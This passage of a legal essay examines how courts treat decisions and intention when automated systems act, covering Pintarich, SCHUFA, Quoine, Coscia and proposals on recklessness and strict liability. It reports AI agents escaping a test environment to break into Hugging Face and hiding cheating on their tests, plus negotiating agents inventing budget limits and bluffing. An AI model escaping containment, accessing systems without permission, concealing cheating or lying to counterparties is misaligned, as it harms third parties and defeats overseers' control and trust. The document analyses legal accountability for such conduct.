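These were remarks at an event and do not bind a court. They fit the case of a person who tells an agent to write fake reviews, because that person has used a tool and should answer for the reviews. Two years earlier, Ferguson had objected when the FTC penalised the maker of a writing tool that other people could use in that way. The remarks fit less well in the case of the repair shop, where the technician told the agent to delete "thesis_old" and it deleted something else. When a power saw does something its user didn't intend, people ask whether the saw was faulty or the user was careless, and either the manufacturer or the user pays, depending on the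 answer.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". For the repair shop, an audit trail would record who gave the agent access to the disk, what the technician asked for and which command the agent ran. Even if no one could explain the network's output, that might be enough to show that the technician had given the agent permission to delete anything on the disk, and that nobody had made a backup.

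## What happens when a legal rule requires a decision or an intention?

Some legal rules apply only if someone decided or intended something, so when a machine produces the outcome, judges have to ask whether anybody did. For example, an Australian tax official can waive interest on a debt only by deciding to, and American hacking law punishes only people who intentionally access a computer. By contrast, a court can find that a repair shop was careless without asking whether its software chose anything.

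### A letter nobody had read

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014, the Australian tax office told him that he owed $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. The resulting dispute ended with the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

Pintarich's accountant asked the office to waive the interest, and an officer, Ian Celantano, took on the request. Pintarich told him by phone that he could borrow enough to pay the tax itself. As Pintarich remembered the call, Celantano replied that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and Pintarich asked for this in writing to show his bank. Celantano wrote in his note of the call that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office continued to consider the interest.

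On 8 December, the office sent a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January. The letter called this a "payout figure" and described it as including interest. Celantano had typed some details into a template, and a computer system had generated and sent the letter. He hadn't read it and could not explain how the sentence about interest got in. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then refused to waive most of the interest and demanded another $344,604.90.

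Pintarich argued that the office could not refuse in 2016 what it had already granted in 2014, so the case depended on whether it had made a decision in 2014. Two of the three appeal judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant his payment would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had concluded only that Pintarich could have more time to pay, and he wrongly believed that he could not waive more than $75,000. Pintarich lost because nobody had decided to waive the interest.

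The four-part test for choosing gives the same result for Celantano, who never compared waiving the interest with charging it. But philosophers developed the ideas behind that test to explain what deciding is, whereas the judges had to rule on whether a government office could go back on its letter.

The third judge, Kerr, accepted that a mental process usually comes before a decision, but thought this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments were already using automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and a statute on business names allowed a computer program's decision to stand as the agency's own. Kerr would have asked whether Celantano was following the office's normal practice and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. Kerr thought that a letter Celantano had dictated and signed without noticing a typing error would still have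 been a decision, because otherwise officials could disown their letters by saying they had meant something else.

The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted they would stay rare, since people increasingly work together with automated systems. The majority also accepted that their test might not suit every issue. In an earlier case, two organisations had applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The court held that by granting one application the council had decided to refuse the other, whether or not anyone had thought about refusing it.

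Pintarich bore most of the cost of the mistake. He still owed nearly all the interest, and the court ordered him to pay the tax office's legal costs. Kerr pointed out that the bank might also have suffered, because it had lent the money after seeing the letter.

Pintarich might have done better under contract law, or under estoppel, a rule that can stop people from going back on a statement someone else has relied on. Both depend largely on what the letter conveyed, not on what Celantano had concluded. The judges raised both arguments at the hearing, but they refused to let Pintarich add them at that stage because the tax office might have presented different evidence at trial.

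### Later changes in Australia

Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, reported that Australia's highest court, the High Court, refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. Huggins regretted the refusal and noted that a journalist had found 29 provisions, across 11 federal agencies, that let computers make decisions on an official's behalf. Under such a provision, an agency should not need to show that any official reached a conclusion. *Deliberation and automation* (2019) argued that either courts should interpret existing principles of administrative law more flexibly or Australia needs new ones.

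Reformers gained a stronger case from robodebt, a scheme in which an automated system wrongly demanded money from many people who had received welfare payments. A royal commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, and the government began consulting on one in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act will also require organisations and agencies to disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that significantly affect people. A taxpayer could then learn that a program was involved, but a court would still have to work out whether a letter like Pintarich's was a decision.

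### A score that was already a decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the word "decision" in almost the opposite way. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay loans. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret.

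EU data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, could argue that it had only calculated a score and that the bank had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost every case.

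The judges worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, the woman could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but it would not owe her an explanation because it had not made a decision.

Calculating a credit score is output selection, like the spam filter's scoring of an email. Nobody at SCHUFA had to think about this woman, and the software did not have to represent lending and refusing as options. By the Australian majority's standard, nobody had decided anything at that stage. The European court counted the score as a decision because of its effect on her. The rulings don't contradict each other, because the courts were interpreting different laws. They show that the law can define a decision either by the process behind it or by its effect.

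A definition based on effect works well when a rule is meant to protect people from an organisation's power, because the organisation can't escape the rule by replacing human deliberation with a machine. A definition based on process is useful when an official has a duty to consider something. If sending a letter were enough to fulfil that duty, an applicant whose file nobody had opened would have no grounds for complaint.

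Courts could use both definitions in the same case. Kerr distinguished a valid decision from a "purported" one, which has practical effect until a court sets it aside. On that approach, a letter that nobody thought about can bind the office that sent it, but a person harmed by the letter can still challenge it on that ground. The Australian majority's test, by contrast, let the tax office benefit from not having thought about its letter.

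### Looking for the programmer's state of mind

Other rules depend on what someone knew or intended. In *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's Court of Appeal had to apply one of them to two computer programs. On 19 April 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut off its supply of outside prices. B2C2, a company that traded there automatically, had programmed its software to quote fallback prices when it lacked market information. One of these was 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software, which was closing some other customers' positions, accepted that price, and B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin.

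Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake. In Singapore, one side's mistake can undo a contract only if the other side knew about it or, in some circumstances, ought to have known. No human trader at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

In 2020, a majority of the court considered what the programmer had known from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. If he had known that only someone making a mistake would accept a price of 10 bitcoin, and had set the price to exploit that mistake, Quoine might have had a defence. The evidence didn't show this. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of their contracts. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of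 the trades. He concluded that such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

Prosecutors have used a similar method. In 2017, an American appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, for "spoofing", which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it. Coscia's software placed large orders and withdrew them within a fraction of a second. Its programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act as a decoy. The program's design was evidence of intention because Coscia had asked for that behaviour and the programmer had written it.

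### When nobody wrote the behaviour

The method works because a programmer wrote the rule that produced the price. The Singapore judges stressed that the programs before them were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, but determinism alone would not be enough. A neural network is also deterministic if its operators always take the most probable output, yet its programmers may have had no idea that it would behave as it did.

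Suppose a company trains a network to trade and rewards it only for profit. The network learns to place large orders and cancel them, because this moves prices in its favour. No line of code describes the tactic, and the programmers never thought about cancelled orders, so they can truthfully tell investigators that they didn't intend it.

The lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that legal tests of intention fail when a program's behaviour can't be traced to anything its makers or users had in mind. A company could then profit from conduct that would be a crime if a trader did it on purpose. Inferring intention from the result alone would be no better, because it would treat accidental results as intended.

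Bathaee proposed a sliding scale. If people closely supervise a program and can explain its behaviour, courts should apply the usual tests of intention. The more opaque and independent the program is, the more courts should ask whether its owner took proper care in deploying and supervising it. He opposed strict liability for all AI because he feared it would hold back innovation. His scale resembles Ayres and Balkin's later proposal of objective standards, except that Bathaee keeps the usual tests of intention wherever they still work.

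Judges can still use part of the Singapore method with a learned system. They can no longer ask what rule the programmers wrote, but they can ask what people at the company knew about the network's tendencies. Suppose the trading company's tests showed that the network placed and cancelled orders to move prices, and a manager released it anyway because it was profitable. Her state of mind would be close to Coscia's, although nobody had asked for the tactic. If nobody at the company had checked how the network behaved, judges would find no such knowledge, however clear the pattern was in its outputs.

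Tools for looking inside networks could provide more of this evidence. If researchers found that the network represented the cancellation before it placed the order, that would be good evidence of a plan in the functional sense. But it would show only that the network had planned to cancel. To convict a person at the company, a prosecutor would still have to show that someone there knew about the plan.

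### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and tried to isolate them from the internet. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the models got out of the test environment on 9 July and two days later broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took about 17,000 actions there in less than two days. Nobody had told them to attack the company. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they were looking for information that would help them with their task.

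Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed some days later that its models were responsible. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluator METR, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 had exchanged messages and files on a shared board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that, according to Painter, the agents had also found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it.

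If people had hidden their cheating like this, it would be strong evidence that they knew they were doing wrong. The agents' concealment at least suggests that their behaviour was directed at a result, because hiding the cheating would have helped them keep a good score. It doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew what was happening.

### What hacking law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking in the United States, contains several offences that require different states of mind.

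| Offence | What the defendant must have done on purpose or knowingly | Fault required for the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | None, because no damage is needed |
| Damage through recklessness | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Recklessness |
| Damage with loss | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | None |
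| Sending harmful code | Knowingly sent the code | Intention |

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think the second offence could apply to a company that turns off a capable model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to outside networks. A prosecutor could argue that such a company recklessly ignored a known risk. But in this offence recklessness applies only to the damage, so the prosecutor would also have to prove that the company intentionally accessed the victim's computer. A company can deliberately lower a model's safeguards without intending to enter Hugging Face's systems.

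The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't fill this gap. In one, a court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who released a computer worm in 1988 that spread much faster than he had expected. He had not intended the damage, but he had written the worm to enter computers he had no permission to use. In the other, Porsche sent out a software update that allegedly damaged its customers' cars. Porsche may not have wanted the damage, but it meant to send the update to those cars.

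In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) found that practitioners disagreed. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. The department's policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, thinks that only the first company whose agents gained unauthorised access could claim not to have known. Kajunju argues that after several incidents, a company can hardly deny that another one would be at least "knowing".

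Repetition changes what companies know, but perhaps not in the way that the Act requires. If Claude Mythos 5 kept overstepping in nine of every 43 runs, anyone who repeated that cybersecurity test 20 times could be 99 per cent sure of another incident. A construction company that builds enough towers can be almost as sure that one of its workers will be hurt, but nobody would say that it knowingly injured him. Near certainty that something will go wrong across many cases is good evidence that someone knew of a risk, but weaker evidence that they knew about a particular break-in, let alone intended it.

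Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) separates three situations. If a user tells an agent to hack, the agent is only the user's tool, and the user's intention is enough. If the user gives vague instructions to an agent with known hacking abilities, a court would probably ask how foreseeable the break-in was. A user who deliberately avoided learning how the agent worked might also be guilty under the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. If neither the developer nor the user could have expected the break-in, intention would be very hard to prove.

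A company's decision or intention is easier to establish when the company knows what its agent is doing, as a civil case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows. Perplexity's AI browser shopped on Amazon for customers who had given it their passwords. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, and alleged that the access continued. A judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered a halt, though the order is on hold during an appeal. Alston & Bird note that the judge focused on the access that continued after Amazon withdrew permission, rather than on whether a person had directed each visit. By contrast, nobody has shown that OpenAI knew its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

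### "OpenAI employee"

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described the difficulty to senators on 30 September 2026. He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident. The result, he said, would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Replacing an employee with a program matters because American courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee's intention then counts as the company's. No established rule does the same for a program's intention, even if the program has something that works like one. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) likewise argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

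The comparison with employees also has limits. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* objects to judging an agent by asking whether a person who did the same things would have broken the law, because agents can do things that people would find very hard. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each did only a small part of the work, there may be no single agent comparable to an employee who planned the whole break-in.

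Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm told senators criminal law has a place, but the need to prove intention could limit its use. He saw more immediate use for negligence, product liability and the rules against unfair business practices. He also asked Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so that proposal would cover it only if Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, counted as critical infrastructure.

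Officials have shown little sign of testing the criminal law. ABC News reported in late September that the FBI had announced no investigation, and that its director, Kash Patel, had suggested focusing on people who create models to commit crimes. On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order, rather than damages, to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The California law requires knowledge, so it may raise much the same problem as the federal one.

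### Treating conduct as intentional

One possible remedy is to let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law has never used intention simply to describe what goes on in someone's mind. In the Virginia case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. American law also recognises contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review, and treats the company's decision to use the software as the necessary intention.

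Gervais and Nay suggest that courts consider five factors:

- how much the system does on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it
- how opaque it is
- how risky the setting is, for example if it deals with children

A court might treat the same conduct by an AI system as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one. Either way, the court would attribute the conduct to the company behind the system, just as an employer answers for an employee's work, and the system would not become a legal person. Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI because a system can't be shamed or deterred, and because its developer or owner would pay any fine.

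They also ran two experiments on AI agents. In 50 trials, agents kept pursuing their goals as one approach after another failed. In 100 simulated negotiations, agents often invented budget limits and other constraints that were not in their instructions. A company that sends such an agent to negotiate can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen bluffing. If the agent falsely tells a supplier that the company can pay no more than €10,000, it seems fair to hold the company responsible for the consequences, as it would be if a human buyer had lied.

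A philosopher might use evidence like the first two factors to argue that an agent acts for a goal. Opacity, by contrast, is a good reason to ease the burden of proof, as the EU's product liability rules do, but a court that counts it as a sign of intention could mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of a plan.

The method also works better in contract law than in criminal law. Contract law protects people who reasonably relied on what someone else seemed to mean, and a fictional intention can serve that purpose. When a court convicts someone of a crime, it publicly declares that they did wrong deliberately, which would be unfair to engineers who did not. Gervais and Nay accept this limit and oppose attributing criminal intention to the machine.

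### Punishing recklessness

For criminal cases, Gervais and Nay prefer to look at the decision to deploy the system. Under the Model Penal Code, which has influenced the law of many American states, a person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Prosecutors could then focus on choices people made, such as lowering safeguards or ignoring a warning, and look for evidence in emails, test results and approvals. People can read most of these records even if nobody can explain how the network works.

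Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, has announced a bill along similar lines. Roll Call reports that it would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Hawley also wants the bill to make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes.

How reckless OpenAI was would depend on what its staff knew before the test. They knew the models could hack, since they were testing that ability, and they had tried to isolate the models. If they had good reason to trust the isolation, they may have been careless at most. Companies that run similar tests now have less excuse, because Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems.

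A rule that depends on awareness can reward companies for not looking, because a company that tests nothing can say it was never aware of a danger. Wilful blindness covers a manager who cancels tests to avoid confirming a suspicion, but not one who never thought about the danger. Negligence would cover both managers, but many people think carelessness alone should rarely lead to prison.

Written records create a similar problem. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to lower a safeguard, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence. Following this advice could make companies think harder before a dangerous test, but lawyers could also prepare the analysis mainly for a future trial. A court would therefore need to ask whether anyone had acted on it.

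### Offences that need no intention

Legislators could instead make it an offence to create certain dangers, whether or not any harm follows. Gervais and Nay suggest such "endangerment" offences for deploying inadequately controlled systems in high-risk settings. Drink-driving laws work similarly, since the police can stop a drunk driver before he hits anyone and do not have to prove that he intended to hit someone.

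A law of this kind could go further and require no fault at all. That would be simple to enforce, but it could convict a team that had followed the best available practice, because of a flaw nobody knew about. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man had collected old bomb casings that he thought the government had abandoned. The US Supreme Court held that stealing government property still required criminal intent, even though the statute did not clearly mention it. Judges may be similarly reluctant to send an engineer to prison for an accident.

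Strict liability is easier to defend when it only requires compensation. If OpenAI had to pay for the damage to Hugging Face however careful it had been, no one would be convicted of a crime, and the cost would fall on the company that chose to run the test. Criminal penalties could then apply to people who ignored a serious risk or broke a specific safety rule.

For example, a statute could prohibit companies from testing a model's hacking abilities unless they isolate the model to a set standard and keep someone on duty who can stop the test. Prosecutors would need to prove how the company had isolated the model and who was on duty, but not what any of the 700 agents had intended.
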